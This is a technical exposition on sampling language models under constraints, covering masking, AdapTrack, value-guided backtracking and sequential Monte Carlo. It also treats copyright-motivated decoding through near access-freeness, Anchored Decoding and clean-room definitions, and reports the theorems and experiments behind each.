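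In the example with A and B, both tokens can lead to a valid ending, so masking leaves A at 90%, whereas conditioning on validity lowers it to 9%. Masking then forces answers that start with A into endings the base model would rarely write. It raises the total probability of valid answers starting with A from 0.009 to 0.9, a factor of 100, while conditioning multiplies every valid answer's probability by 1/0.099, or about 10. Masking therefore moves further from the base model, with a max divergence of at least 4.6 nats compared with 2.3.

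Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that masking gives the correct next-token probabilities only if every permitted token has the same chance of leading to a valid ending under the base model. They also show that the KL divergence between the masked and correct next-token distributions is at most the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest of these chances. In the example, the bound is log 90, or 4.5 nats, and the actual divergence is 1.8 nats.

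The distortion can also be negligible. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) consider a string of random bits that must include at least one 0. Masking affects sampling only if every bit before the last is a 1, in which case it forces the last bit to be 0. This doubles the probability of one string and leaves the probabilities of the others almost exactly right.

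### Going back after a dead end

Li, Li and Li (2025), in *AdapTrack*, found that masking can seriously distort code completion. In one example, a model had to call the PyTorch function that computes the rank of a matrix. Before masking, it gave 57.44% probability to the old name, matrix_rank, which no longer exists in PyTorch 2.0, 19.21% to the current name, linalg.matrix_rank, and only 0.20% to matrix_power, which does something else. Masking could not forbid the opening token "matrix", because matrix_power also starts with it. Once the model had written "matrix_", the checker blocked "rank", so matrix_power ended up with 57.70% and the correct name with 20.12%. True conditioning would have given the correct name at least 45% and matrix_power about 1% at most.

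AdapTrack corrects this by going back to earlier tokens. For each partial answer it has visited, it stores an estimate, initially 1, of the share of completions that are valid. When the checker blocks some tokens, AdapTrack lowers the estimates for all the shorter partial answers that led there and recalculates how probable each earlier token should have been. It keeps each earlier token with a probability equal to the new figure divided by the old one, and otherwise replaces it. In the PyTorch example, the probability of "matrix" drops from 60.46% to 0.55%, so AdapTrack keeps it 0.91% of the time.

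In one simple test problem, a model writes five random bits, and the only valid strings are 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. Each should have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2. AdapTrack also starts with 0 half the time. If it starts with 0, it discovers at each of the next four bits that a 1 would be invalid, and keeps the initial 0 with probabilities 2/3, 3/5, 5/9 and 9/17 in turn. Multiplying these by the initial 1/2 gives 00000 a probability of exactly 1/17.

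Li and colleagues prove that the sequences explored during decoding keep the same relative probabilities as under the base model. They tested the method on TensorFlow functions whose names had changed between versions, using 419 synthetic prompts and 1,000 GitHub files. They also tested it on the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, translated into TypeScript. The first two rows of the table show the models with the largest relative gains over masking.

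| Task and model | No constraint | Masking | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic TensorFlow calls, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 5.97% | 10.98% | 50.60% |
| TensorFlow calls from GitHub, StarCoder2 7B | 15.90% | 29.80% | 41.40% |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 65.41% | 64.15% | 69.18% |
| MBPP, StarCoder2 7B | 56.67% | 52.05% | 54.36% |

These results come from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, whereas the proof covers random sampling. With three random samples per problem, the success rate in the first row also rises, from 25.31% under masking to 56.62%. On the synthetic prompts, AdapTrack called the language model about 20% more often than masking in one setting and 60% more often in the other. Backtracking by at most two to eight tokens was enough for most of the benefit.

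In the last row, AdapTrack does better than masking but worse than unconstrained decoding. Li and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the type checker, which sometimes rejects correct programs. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, studied this problem using masking and the same type checker as the AdapTrack tests. The checker doesn't support several TypeScript features, including calls to functions defined later in the program. Across six models, unconstrained decoding produced more working programs in all but two settings, and in those two the difference was not significant. At a low temperature, Qwen-2.5 32B solved 82.3% of the HumanEval problems without the constraint and 72.3% with it. Often the checker had blocked the model's most likely continuation, and the model then generated rambling text until it ran out of time or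 tokens.

In further experiments, Biagiola and colleagues enforced only syntax and varied how much of the language the checker accepted. A checker that accepted all of it raised the number of working programs by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. An incomplete checker lowered that number by up to 97%. Better sampling can't fix this, because conditioning on a wrong rule excludes the correct programs that the rule rejects.

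### How much a process verifier saves

Botta and colleagues count how many times a program must call the language model to find an acceptable answer. In their simplest example, the model writes D random bits and the only acceptable answer is all zeros. Drawing whole answers takes 2^D attempts on average. If a process verifier can reject each wrong bit as soon as it is drawn, the program needs an average of two draws per bit, or 2D draws. For 100 bits, that is 200 draws of a single bit instead of about 10^30 whole answers.

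The paper also shows that some tasks are hard for every algorithm without a process verifier. In one, an answer is acceptable if it has an even number of ones. The language model writes every bit but the last at random, then chooses the last bit to make the number of ones odd, except after one secret beginning. To find an acceptable answer that the model can produce, the algorithm has to find that beginning, and each wrong guess rules out only itself. For answers of D bits, the paper puts the expected number of calls at 2^(D−1) or more. Half of that is more accurate, since a search without repeats finds the secret about halfway through on average, but the number is still exponential in D.

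This example also shows what information a process verifier needs. Botta and colleagues define a process verifier as a program that decides whether a given beginning can be extended to an acceptable answer. Here, every beginning can be extended to an answer with an even number of ones, so such a verifier would accept them all and would not help. A value function would solve the problem, because it depends on how the base model completes the answer and is positive only while the answer follows the secret.

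A further theorem shows that a task can be hard even if the base model is just a series of coin flips. Each flip decides whether to include a number from a list, and the chosen numbers must add up to a given total. Checking an answer is fast, but finding one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. An exact process verifier would make the task easy because the program could decide on each number in turn. Computing that verifier must therefore be NP-hard too. In practice, developers use approximate verifiers.

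### How small errors grow

Rohatgi and colleagues show how the next-token rule can fail even when the verifier is nearly right about every partial answer. The base model generates *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability at each position, and an answer is acceptable if it contains no *c*. With exact values, the rule chooses *a* and *b* half the time each. If the verifier overvalues by 10% every partial answer that ends in *a*, the probability of choosing *a* rises to 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%.

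The verifier never errs by more than 10%, even on a long run of a's, but the program applies the error again at every token. The number of a's in an answer drifts away from half, and the drift grows faster than the random variation:

| Length in tokens | Average number of a's | Correct average | Shift in standard deviations | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.4 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
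| 1,000 | 524 | 500 | 1.5 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,238 | 5,000 | 4.8 | 0.98 |

A verifier with errors of only 1% would produce about the same shifts in answers 100 times as long.

The errors accumulate because the verifier's estimates are inconsistent. The value of a beginning should equal the average value one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities, but for a beginning that ends in b, the estimates one token later average 5% more than the estimate for the beginning itself. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors don't accumulate if the estimates satisfy this equality, because they are then the exact value function for a slightly different final weight. CD-Q's training moves its estimates towards the same kind of consistency, though for expected scores instead of expected weights.

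Errors can also come from a delay in the verifier. In another example, the base model writes random bits, and each 1 multiplies the final weight by e, about 2.72. The correct sampler writes a 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or 73%. Suppose the verifier returns the correct value for the partial answer without its latest token. Its estimates are still within a factor of 1.9 of the truth, but they are the same whether the latest token is 0 or 1, so sampling with them produces a 1 half the time, just as the base model does. Such a delay is plausible in practice, since the effect of a step in an argument or a program may only become clear later.

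### Value-guided backtracking

One token later, the delayed verifier shows whether the previous choice was good, but a program that can only add tokens can't go back and change it. Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, which lets the program delete tokens. They adapted it from a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989, which turns approximate counting into accurate sampling.

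VGB treats all possible beginnings as a tree, with the empty answer at the root and complete answers at the leaves. The program starts at the root and repeats the following steps:

1. With probability 1/2, stay put. The proof needs this pause to ensure that the walk settles down.
2. Otherwise, give the option of deleting the last token a weight equal to the verifier's estimate for the current beginning.
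3. Give each possible next token a weight equal to its base probability times the estimate for the longer beginning.
4. Choose one of these options with probability proportional to its weight.

The walk corrects errors because it uses the same link strengths to move up and down the tree. The link between each beginning x and its parent has strength p0(x) · V̂(x), where V̂ is the verifier's estimate. At every point in the tree, the weights above are proportional to the strengths of the adjoining links. By a standard result, such a walk eventually spends time at each point in proportion to the total strength of its links. A complete answer y has only one link, and if V̂(y) equals the correct final weight w(y), that link's strength is p0(y) · w(y), which is exactly the weight of y in the tilted distribution. Wrong estimates for unfinished answers change how long the walk takes, but not the relative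 frequencies of the complete answers.

In the example with a, b and c, the program deletes the last letter in 51.2% of its moves when that letter is a, but in only 48.8% when it is b, excluding pauses and the ends of the tree. The 10% error that makes the program choose a too often also makes it delete a more often. With the delayed verifier, the program moves forward 59% of the time after a 1 and only 35% of the time after a 0, so it uses the late information.

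### What the theorems on VGB guarantee

The stronger of the two theorems assumes exact weights for all complete answers and estimates within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value for all unfinished ones. For answers of H tokens, the walk needs about H² · (1 + ε)^4 · log(1/δ) steps, ignoring constants and further logarithms. If it stops at a complete answer, that answer comes from a distribution within a total variation distance of δ of the target. The chance of stopping at a complete answer may be as low as 1/(8(1 + ε)H), so the program may need many runs, which brings the total to about H³ steps. A version that stays longer at complete answers reduces the total to about H².

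The amount of computation is far below exponential but still large. With an exact value function, the walk is equally likely to go forward or back at any unfinished answer beyond the root, so it takes H² moves on average to complete an answer. A 100-token answer therefore takes 10,000 moves, compared with 100 under the next-token rule. Many moves return to partial answers the program has already evaluated, so caching would presumably save a large share of the computation. Treating a block of tokens as a single step shortens the walk, but the program then can't list every possible next step and has to use rejection sampling for each move.

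The assumption about unfinished answers is also demanding, because it fails if a learned verifier gives a value of zero to a beginning that could still succeed. The walk then never reaches that beginning. The other theorem therefore requires only a limit on the average errors. Over beginnings of answers from the tilted distribution, the ratio of the estimate to the true value and the inverse ratio must each average at most 1 + ε. The program also doesn't need to know the final weights exactly.

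The guarantee is then much weaker. After on the order of H^5 · (1 + ε)^6/δ^4 steps, VGB gives answers at least a small fraction of their target probability, except for a set whose total target probability is at most δ. With H = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the covered answers could still be 58,000 times too rare, and the formula gives nearly 2 · 10^14 steps before constants and logarithms. Rohatgi and colleagues did not try to optimise the dependence on length. The theorem mainly shows that average accuracy can be enough to avoid exponential running time.

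They also prove that some weaker conditions, including a small average error on the base model's own answers, are not enough for any efficient algorithm. Developers usually train value functions on those answers, so a verifier can do well in training and still misjudge the rare partial answers that lead to good final ones.

### Experiments with VGB

In the experiments, the program stopped as soon as it reached a complete answer. This saves time but can bias the result, and the theorems don't apply to this version. In the delayed example with two-token answers, 73% of answers start with a 1 under the target distribution, compared with 50% under the next-token rule with the delayed verifier. Stopping at the first complete answer gives 0.594/(0.594 + 0.350), or 63%, which corrects about half of the next-token rule's error.

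One test used strings of nested brackets, such as "[()]". Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model on strings of 32 brackets, 80% of them square, then had it complete an unusual beginning of 16 round brackets. They trained the value function on 10,000 of the model's completions. The comparison methods drew 2 to 32 candidate blocks at a time, each 1 to 16 tokens long, and either kept the best or used rejection sampling. The limit of 32 candidates kept the number of calls to the language model about equal. No setting of these methods beat VGB on both accuracy and the number of different correct answers. On 12 other unusual beginnings, once the value function had some training, VGB also came closer to the target distribution than the next-token rule did. It needed fewer calls than rejection sampling of whole strings.

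In another test, Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. Both VGB and the next-token rule could check finished test cases exactly, so the comparison measured only how closely the accepted ones followed the target distribution. Each method produced 1,000 accepted test cases in each of 20 runs. The error in the distribution of lengths was 69.8 for VGB and 92.2 for the next-token rule, a moderately clear difference given standard errors of 8.0 and 6.6. The methods were about equal in the types of objects they used and in the share of distinct test cases (37.4% compared with 37.0%).

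VGB also improved on masking in a task that used no trained value function, writing 32 tokens of English without the letter "e". Rohatgi and colleagues set the estimate to α^m for a beginning without an "e", where m is the number of tokens left and α is a constant below one, and to zero for a beginning with one. α doesn't affect masking, because all the candidate tokens at a given position share the same factor, but it controls how often VGB goes back. Over a broad range of α, GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than masking's, and a larger Qwen model gave them higher probabilities. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that VGB's advantages mostly require more computation.

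### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects poor early choices by developing many partial answers side by side. The program extends each of N partial answers by a token or a block drawn from the base model, and gives each a weight:

weight = V̂(longer beginning) / V̂(shorter beginning)

It then draws N partial answers from this set with replacement, in proportion to their weights, so promising ones may appear several times and weak ones tend to disappear. At the last step, the correct final weight replaces the estimate in the numerator. Multiplying the weights along an answer cancels every intermediate estimate, so the output approaches the tilted distribution as N grows, provided that no salvageable partial answer has an estimate of zero. As in VGB, errors in the intermediate estimates affect how much computation is needed but not the limit.

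In the example with A and B, about 90 out of 100 partial answers start with A and 10 with B. With exact values, the A's have a total weight of 90 · 0.01 = 0.9 and the B's have 10 · 0.9 = 9, so after resampling about 9% start with A, as they should. With only four partial answers, there is a 66% chance that none starts with B, and resampling can't add a beginning that the program never drew. On average, about two-thirds of the four therefore start with A after resampling. VGB can still find B because it can return to the root.

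The methods also require different kinds of computation, which the table compares for a 500-token answer. Blocks are 32 tokens long, and one verifier call per position scores all the possible next tokens.

| Method | Tokens or moves | Verifier calls |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token rule | 500 | 500 |
| Block-wise best-of-6 | 3,000 | 96 |
| Best-of-50 | 25,000 | 50 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, N = 50, resampling after each block | 25,000 | 800 |
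| VGB, one token per move, until the first complete answer | About 250,000 | Up to 250,000 |

The figure for VGB assumes exact values and leaves out both pauses and the savings from caching. VGB also has to make its moves one after another, whereas sequential Monte Carlo can extend all its partial answers in parallel and, with enough hardware, finish in little more time than a single answer takes. But sequential Monte Carlo lacks best-of-N's limit on how much more likely a rare outcome can become, because a partial answer can become up to N times as likely at each resampling.

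Beam search keeps the highest-scoring partial answers instead of sampling them at random, and Rohatgi and colleagues show that it can fail even with an exact value function. They also cite 2025 experiments with sequential Monte Carlo by Isha Puri and co-authors as evidence that random sampling works better than searching for the highest score when the process verifier is imperfect.

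## Mixing a capable model with a trusted one under a budget

A verifier can detect a copied poem only if the developer has given it that poem for comparison. Developers often don't know which texts a model has memorised, so some methods instead keep the model's output distribution close to that of a trusted model that wasn't trained on those texts. Researchers have developed this approach furthest for copyright protection.

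### Near access-freeness

In the United States, a copyright holder suing over copying must prove that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar, so two poets who independently write the same poem don't infringe. Vyas and colleagues turned access into a condition on a model's outputs. For each copyrighted work c in the training data, they assume a safe model trained without c. A model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every c, its output distribution diverges by at most k bits from that of the safe model for c. The divergence can be KL or the max divergence. With the max divergence, the event bound from earlier implies that the model is at most 2^k times as likely to output a near copy of c as the safe model is.

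Training a separate safe model for every work would be far too expensive, but two models can be enough. The developer splits the data so that no work appears in both halves, and trains a model on each half. Whatever c is, at least one of the two models never saw it. Call their output distributions q1 and q2, and combine them by taking the smaller probability for each answer:

p(y) = min( q1(y), q2(y) ) / Z

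Z is the sum of min(q1(y), q2(y)) over all answers y. Since p(y) cannot exceed q1(y)/Z or q2(y)/Z, the max divergence of p from either model is at most log(1/Z).

Suppose that, on some prompt, the first model recites a poem half the time and otherwise gives the same ordinary answers as the second model, which has a 10^−30 chance of producing the poem. Z is then about 0.5, so the combined model is within one bit of both models and produces the poem with probability about 2 · 10^−30. The bound weakens as the models disagree more, because Z equals one minus the total variation distance between them.

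Z is hard to compute for long answers, so Vyas and colleagues also propose a rejection-based version, which draws answers from a model trained on all the data and discards any whose probability under that model is too far above their probability under the safe model. In a demonstration with small images, they added many copies of two images to the data and put each image in a different half. The model trained on each half memorised the image in that half and did not generate the other.

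Developers of existing models can't easily use this construction, because they would have to split their training data and retrain. Splitting the data is also difficult if a popular novel appears in hundreds of reviews and forum posts.

### The per-token problem

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) replaces the many safe models with a single trusted model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. If that text contains no protected works, the trusted model is a safe model for every protected work. The capable model can be any language model whose next-token probabilities are available, and neither model needs further training.

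Let pT and pC be the next-token probabilities of the trusted and the capable model after the same text. At each token, the program looks for the distribution p closest to the capable model within a limit on its distance from the trusted one:

minimise KL(p ‖ pC), subject to KL(p ‖ pT) ≤ budget for this token

Put a price λ on the second divergence, as β did for the tilted distribution. The two terms then combine into

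KL(p ‖ pC) + λ · KL(p ‖ pT) = (1 + λ) · [ KL(p ‖ pw) − log Z ],

where w = 1/(1 + λ) and

pw = pT^(1−w) · pC^w / Z.

Only KL(p ‖ pw) depends on p, and it is zero when p equals pw. The solution is therefore pw, a weighted geometric mean of the two models. It is also a tilted distribution, with the trusted model as the base, log(pC/pT) as the score and 1/w as β.

The program must still find the weight w. At w = 0 the mixture is the trusted model, and its KL divergence from that model rises steadily as w increases. If the capable model is already within the budget, the program samples from it directly. Otherwise it searches for the w at which the divergence equals the budget, using at most 20 rounds of Newton's method. If a Newton step would leave the interval known to contain the answer, the program halves the interval instead.

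For example, suppose the next word of a memorised passage has a probability of 99% under the capable model and 1% under the trusted one. With a budget of 0.5 nats, w is 0.36 and the word comes up 22% of the time. With 3 nats, w is 0.63 and the word comes up 77% of the time.

He and colleagues also solve the problem with the max divergence instead of KL. The program scales up the capable model's probabilities and caps each token's probability at e^k times its probability under the trusted model, where k is the token's budget. The memorised word then appears 1.6% of the time with a budget of 0.5 nats and 20% of the time with 3 nats.

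### Spending the budget over a response

A fixed limit per token would waste budget wherever the two models agree. Anchored Decoding therefore lets unspent budget accumulate. The developer chooses a rate k, and token number t gets

max( 0, t · k − KL spent on earlier tokens − prefix debt ).

The prefix debt is a deduction from the budget for prompts that the capable model seems to have memorised. The program computes log(pC/pT) for every token of the prompt, counts negative values as zero and averages the five largest. A famous opening line produces a large debt because the capable model predicts its unusual words much better than the trusted model does. With k = 0.5 and a debt of 4 nats, the first eight generated tokens have no budget and come from the trusted model alone.

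Induction shows that the whole response stays within budget. Suppose the first t − 1 tokens use at most (t − 1) · k minus the debt, or zero if that is negative. Token t uses no more than its allowance, so the total either stays the same or rises to at most t · k minus the debt. A response of T tokens therefore never uses more than T · k. This holds for every text the program could write, so it also holds on average, and by the chain rule the average total is the KL divergence of the whole response from the trusted model. The same argument works for the max divergence.

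The program adjusts both models for temperature and repetition before mixing them, so the guarantee is relative to the trusted model at the same sampling settings.

### What 100 nats allow

He and colleagues tested values of k from 0.1 to 20 with responses of up to 200 tokens. The total budget for a 200-token response therefore ranged from 20 to 4,000 nats, and was 100 nats at k = 0.5.

Whether a budget of 100 nats rules out copying a passage depends on how improbable the passage is under the trusted model. If the trusted model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of e^−3, or about 5%, the whole passage has a probability of e^−150. A KL budget of 100 nats still allows a steered model to produce it with a probability of about 0.67, while a max-divergence budget of the same size allows at most e^−50, or about 2 · 10^−22.

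However, Anchored Decoding is stricter than its KL guarantee, because the induction limits the divergence used on every text, not just the average. Suppose the capable model has memorized a passage, so that following it uses 3 nats per token. If the passage starts at the first token of the response and there is no prefix debt, Anchored Decoding can use only 0.5 nats per token. It then continues the passage with a probability of 38% at each token, so it almost never gets past the first few words.

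If the passage instead comes after 150 tokens on which the two models agree, the program has 75 nats in reserve. It copies the first 30 tokens of the passage with certainty before the reserve runs out, but it is still very unlikely to copy all 50. The table gives the chance that it does.

| | k = 0.5 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget (nats) | 100 | 300 |
| Highest chance under the KL guarantee | 0.67 | 1 |
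| Highest chance under a max-divergence guarantee | 2 · 10^−22 | 1 |
| Anchored Decoding, passage at the start | 6 · 10^−22 | 2 · 10^−8 |
| Anchored Decoding, passage after 150 tokens of agreement | 3 · 10^−9 | 1 |

With k = 1.5, the total budget is twice what the passage requires, so neither guarantee rules out copying. Any protection then depends on when the budget becomes available. That timing helps if copying usually starts early. He and colleagues found that when the capable model continued excerpts from novels, most of the copied runs began near the start of the continuation.

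One of their examples shows that the total budget can matter little. Given the opening of Donna Tartt's *The Goldfinch*, Llama 3.1 70B reproduced the next 15 words of the novel. Anchored Decoding did the same with k = 15, but not with k = 1, 3, 5 or 10. In those four runs, the continuation began with a full stop, as the trusted model's own did, and went on to a different story. With 100-token responses, k = 10 means a total budget of 1,000 nats, which is too large to rule out copying such a short passage. A different first token was probably enough to lead the capable model away from the text it had memorised.

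### Copying and quality in the experiments

The experiments combined two trusted models with three capable ones. The trusted models were Comma 7B, an existing model trained on openly licensed text, and TinyComma 1.8B, which He and colleagues trained on 169.5 billion tokens of similar text. The capable models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout. None of the models had been tuned to follow instructions.

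TinyComma and Llama 3.1 split text into the same tokens, so the program could mix them token by token. It mixed the other five pairs byte by byte (a byte is roughly one letter). To find the probability of each next byte, it added up the probabilities of the tokens that could produce it. Responses in these byte-level runs could be up to 800 bytes long, about the length of 200 tokens, so the same k allows four times the total budget of a 200-token run.

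To measure copying, He and colleagues had the models continue excerpts from 16 novels still under copyright. They compared each continuation with the real text on six measures of overlap, including the longest shared run of words and the share of words in common. They then expressed the reduction in copying as

(overlap of the capable model − overlap of the method) / (overlap of the capable model − overlap of the trusted model)

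and averaged it over the six measures. A value of 100% means no more overlap than with the trusted model, which shares some common phrases with any novel by chance. The figure describes average overlap, so a reduction of 75% doesn't mean that the chance of copying a long passage falls by 75%. The word-based measures also cover only the first 100 words of a continuation, whereas the reserve of unspent budget is largest near the end.

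GPT-4.1-mini rated the fluency of the continuations from 1 to 5. For factuality, the models wrote short biographies of 183 people, and GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against web search results. The factuality score is the share of claims that the results supported.

He et al. compared methods at settings that reduced copying by at least 75%, a threshold they chose. The table gives the best factuality and fluency each method reached at those settings.

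| Trusted and capable model | Trusted model alone | CP-Fuse | TokenSwap | Anchored Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyComma, Llama 3.1 | 0.09 / 3.0 | 0.20 / 3.21 | 0.44 / 3.77 | 0.53 / 4.02 |
| Comma, Llama 3.1 | 0.16 / 4.1 | 0.23 / 3.75 | 0.49 / 3.90 | 0.52 / 4.23 |
| TinyComma, Qwen 2.5 | 0.09 / 3.0 | 0.18 / 3.26 | 0.37 / 3.80 | 0.48 / 4.27 |
| Comma, Qwen 2.5 | 0.16 / 4.1 | 0.25 / 3.95 | 0.42 / 3.98 | 0.49 / 4.30 |
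| TinyComma, Llama 4 | 0.09 / 3.0 | 0.27 / 3.97 | 0.47 / 3.75 | 0.56 / 4.43 |
| Comma, Llama 4 | 0.16 / 4.1 | 0.37 / 4.30 | Below 75% | 0.56 / 4.46 |

CP-Fuse mixes two models so that the result stays about equally close to both. TokenSwap takes the probabilities of common words such as "the" and "of" from the small model and all others from the large one. Three other methods used only the capable model. A system prompt against copying had almost no effect. The other two, blocking word sequences from a retrieved source text and lowering the probability of words that the source makes more likely, sometimes reached the threshold, but their output was less factual and less fluent than Anchored Decoding's.

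The comparison somewhat favours Anchored Decoding, which had 11 settings of k to choose from, whereas CP-Fuse and TokenSwap ran with one setting each. CP-Fuse was also at a disadvantage, as He and colleagues acknowledge, because its designers intended it for two equally good models trained on separate data. Still, Anchored Decoding had the highest scores for all six pairs, and it led TokenSwap in fluency by at least 0.25 points.

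For TinyComma and Llama 3.1 70B, He and colleagues single out k = 1.5 as a representative setting above the 75% threshold. As the previous table shows, the 300 nats it allows would not rule out copying a 50-token passage at 3 nats per token. The guarantee therefore does not explain the 75% reduction at this setting, which is an experimental result for these novels and prompts. A useful guarantee for such passages requires a smaller k, whichever divergence the budget limits. At k = 0.7, the max-divergence guarantee would limit the chance of copying such a passage to about 0.005%. The KL guarantee would need a k of about 0.007 to limit that chance to 1%.

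A smaller k makes the output less factual. He et al. illustrate this with a biography of the South Korean singer IU. With k = 0.5, the program described her as an American born in Los Angeles. With k = 1 it gave the right country, and with k = 2 it wrote the same text as Llama 3.1 70B. Across the biographies, accuracy recovered quickly for well-known people as k rose, and more slowly for obscure people. This happens because the program can't distinguish a memorised sentence from a rare fact. In both cases, the capable model gives a high probability to a word that the trusted model rates as unlikely.

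At k = 1.5, the method did about as well as Llama 3.1 70B on question answering, summarization and short programming problems, with 400 samples per task. It also had the best trade-off on 560 *New York Times* articles and in a small test that counted how often a story reused a novel's characters. The researchers switched off the prefix debt for the character test because it can reduce fluency there.

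### Ablations and cost

He et al. also removed or replaced parts of the method, using TinyComma and Llama 3.1 70B. Two variants kept about the same limit on the total budget but used it differently. One gave every token the same allowance and didn't carry over any unused part, and the other sampled from the capable model until the budget ran out. Both had a worse trade-off between copying and quality than the original method, which supports the view that when the budget is used matters more than its total size. With 300 nats available at once, for example, the second variant could follow a memorised passage for 100 tokens at 3 nats each.

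Removing the prefix debt and averaging over all the tokens in the prompt each made the trade-off slightly but consistently worse. Averaging hides the few revealing tokens. Mixing the models also worked better than switching between them, whether the program switched based on their divergence or used the trusted model only for the first part of the output.

The max-divergence version had a better trade-off for fluency and a worse one for factuality. He and colleagues prefer KL because courts consider overall similarity rather than whether a single word was highly probable. But the max-divergence guarantee covers whole passages as well as single words. The loss of factuality could be worth accepting for a developer who wants to rule out long copies and sets k low enough.

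The extra computation is small when the trusted model is small. For TinyComma and Llama 3.1 70B, generation took about 1.1 times as long as with Llama alone, and the arithmetic per token rose by 2.6%. The first token appeared after 196 milliseconds instead of 181. Byte-by-byte generation took 1.5 times as long, and the first byte appeared after 3.6 seconds, mostly because of the prefix debt. Without the debt, generation took 1.2 times as long and the first byte appeared after 0.19 seconds.

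### Near access-free models that copy

Even a near access-free model can reproduce its training data. Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves this in two ways.

The first proof concerns prompts that depend on the training data, and the construction with two halves shows how it works. Suppose the first model always responds to a description of a poem's theme with the poem, while the second has a 10^−30 chance of writing it. For every other answer, the smaller of the two probabilities is zero, so after rescaling, the combined model gives the poem every time. In the earlier example, the first model recited the poem only half the time, so both models also gave some probability to ordinary answers.

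This doesn't contradict Vyas and colleagues' theorem, because their construction sets no fixed limit for all prompts. On this prompt the divergence is about 100 bits, just enough to make the poem a certain output. Yet a user who wrote such a prompt would have done nothing wrong, since copyright protects a poem's wording and not its ideas.

Cohen's other proof applies even if the limit is the same for every prompt and extremely small. Vyas and colleagues argue that leaking a few bits about a work may violate someone's privacy but is unlikely to infringe copyright. Cohen shows that the leaks can add up, because the definition limits each response separately and not what a user can assemble from many. He constructs a model in which every response is almost indistinguishable from random noise, but a user who sends enough prompts can recover the entire training set.

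Both proofs rely on training methods that Cohen designed to fail. They show that near access-freeness is not enough to prevent copying, but they don't show that ordinary models fail in these ways, and Cohen accepts that the condition may still give useful protection in practice. Cohen also reviews some experimental evidence from an attack on image models by Xiang Li, Qianli Shen and Kenji Kawaguchi. With an image's original caption as the prompt, a single output infringed 0.40% of the time. The rate rose to 13.64% when the attacker sampled repeatedly and kept the output closest to the original. The researchers had changed the rejection rule, so the theorem of Vyas and colleagues doesn't apply directly to their test.

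Anchored Decoding sets a fixed limit for every prompt, which prevents the first kind of failure if the limit is small enough. The poem in the example has a surprisal of 69 nats under the second model, so a KL budget of 100 nats would not prevent that failure. The problem of many prompts remains because each response gets a new budget.

### Legal objections

Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann object that near access-freeness misreads the law. As Cohen reports their argument, people who copied a work can't defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen agrees. If a model's output closely resembles a work in its training data, the defendant had access to that work through the model, and comparing the model with one that lacked access doesn't change this. He thinks near access-freeness can help only by making similar outputs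 unlikely.

Niva Elkin-Koren and co-authors argue more broadly that copyright can't be reduced to privacy. They consider mathematical conditions of this kind too strict in some ways, because copyright law permits fair use and the use of ideas, facts and public-domain works. They also consider the conditions too lenient in other ways, because a passage from one novel may appear in many reviews and quotations, so removing the novel from the training data doesn't remove the passage.

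Cohen replies that nobody proposes to replace copyright law with a formula. He is looking for conditions sufficient to prevent infringement. Such a condition can be stricter than necessary but not too lenient, so he takes the problem of repeated passages seriously. This problem also affects Anchored Decoding. Cohen and his colleagues acknowledge that openly licensed data can contain famous lines from protected books, which the trusted model may then reproduce. Cohen points out that licensing every item doesn't solve the problem either, because a licensed parody can contain wording from a work the developer has no licence to copy.

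Vyas and colleagues don't claim to rule out infringement in all settings, and He and colleagues warn readers not to draw legal conclusions from their work. A user may be liable even without intending to infringe because, as Cohen notes, copyright law generally imposes strict liability. Cohen thinks this can be unjust when a user has no practical way to find out whether an output infringes.

### Clean-room protection

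Cohen's alternative definition protects careful users instead of limiting each response. He takes the idea from clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product from a description of what the original does. They never see the original, so any similarity must come from their own independent work.

The definition compares two situations. In the real one, a user works with the model for as long as they like and then produces a final text or image. In the clean room, the same user works with a model whose training data contained neither a given work c nor anything derived from it. The user is β-blameless if, for every such c, the probability that their final product in the clean room resembles c, or any other work absent from the data, is at most β. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if, for every β-blameless user, the probability of copying any copyrighted work in the real situation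 is at most κ.

Someone who pastes a poem into the prompt and asks for a copy would also get one in the clean room, so that person is not blameless and the definition does not protect them. Because the definition depends only on the final product, it covers any number of prompts, including prompts that describe a work's ideas. Cohen proves that, under mild assumptions, it excludes the training methods from his counterexamples.

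He also proves that differentially private training meets the definition if the dataset is "golden", meaning that at most one item derives from any given copyrighted work. Removing c and everything derived from it then removes at most one item. Differential privacy ensures that removing one item changes the probability of any final product by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A β-blameless user therefore copies c with a probability of at most e^ε · β + δ. Adding this up over the N copyrighted works that the data draws on, and adding β for all other works, gives

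κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ.

This requirement is demanding. With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and a negligible δ, a user who accepts a 10% risk of copying needs a β of about 3 · 10^−9, and one who accepts a risk of one in a billion needs about 3 · 10^−17. (Cohen gives about 10^−6 and 10^−15 for these cases, apparently leaving out the factor e^ε.) Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β between 10^−6 and 10^−9. Only values near the bottom of that range are small enough for the 10% risk, and none are small enough for the one-in-a-billion risk. Cohen considers the factor N too pessimistic, because a realistic picture of a bird, for example, could not infringe on most of the works in a dataset.

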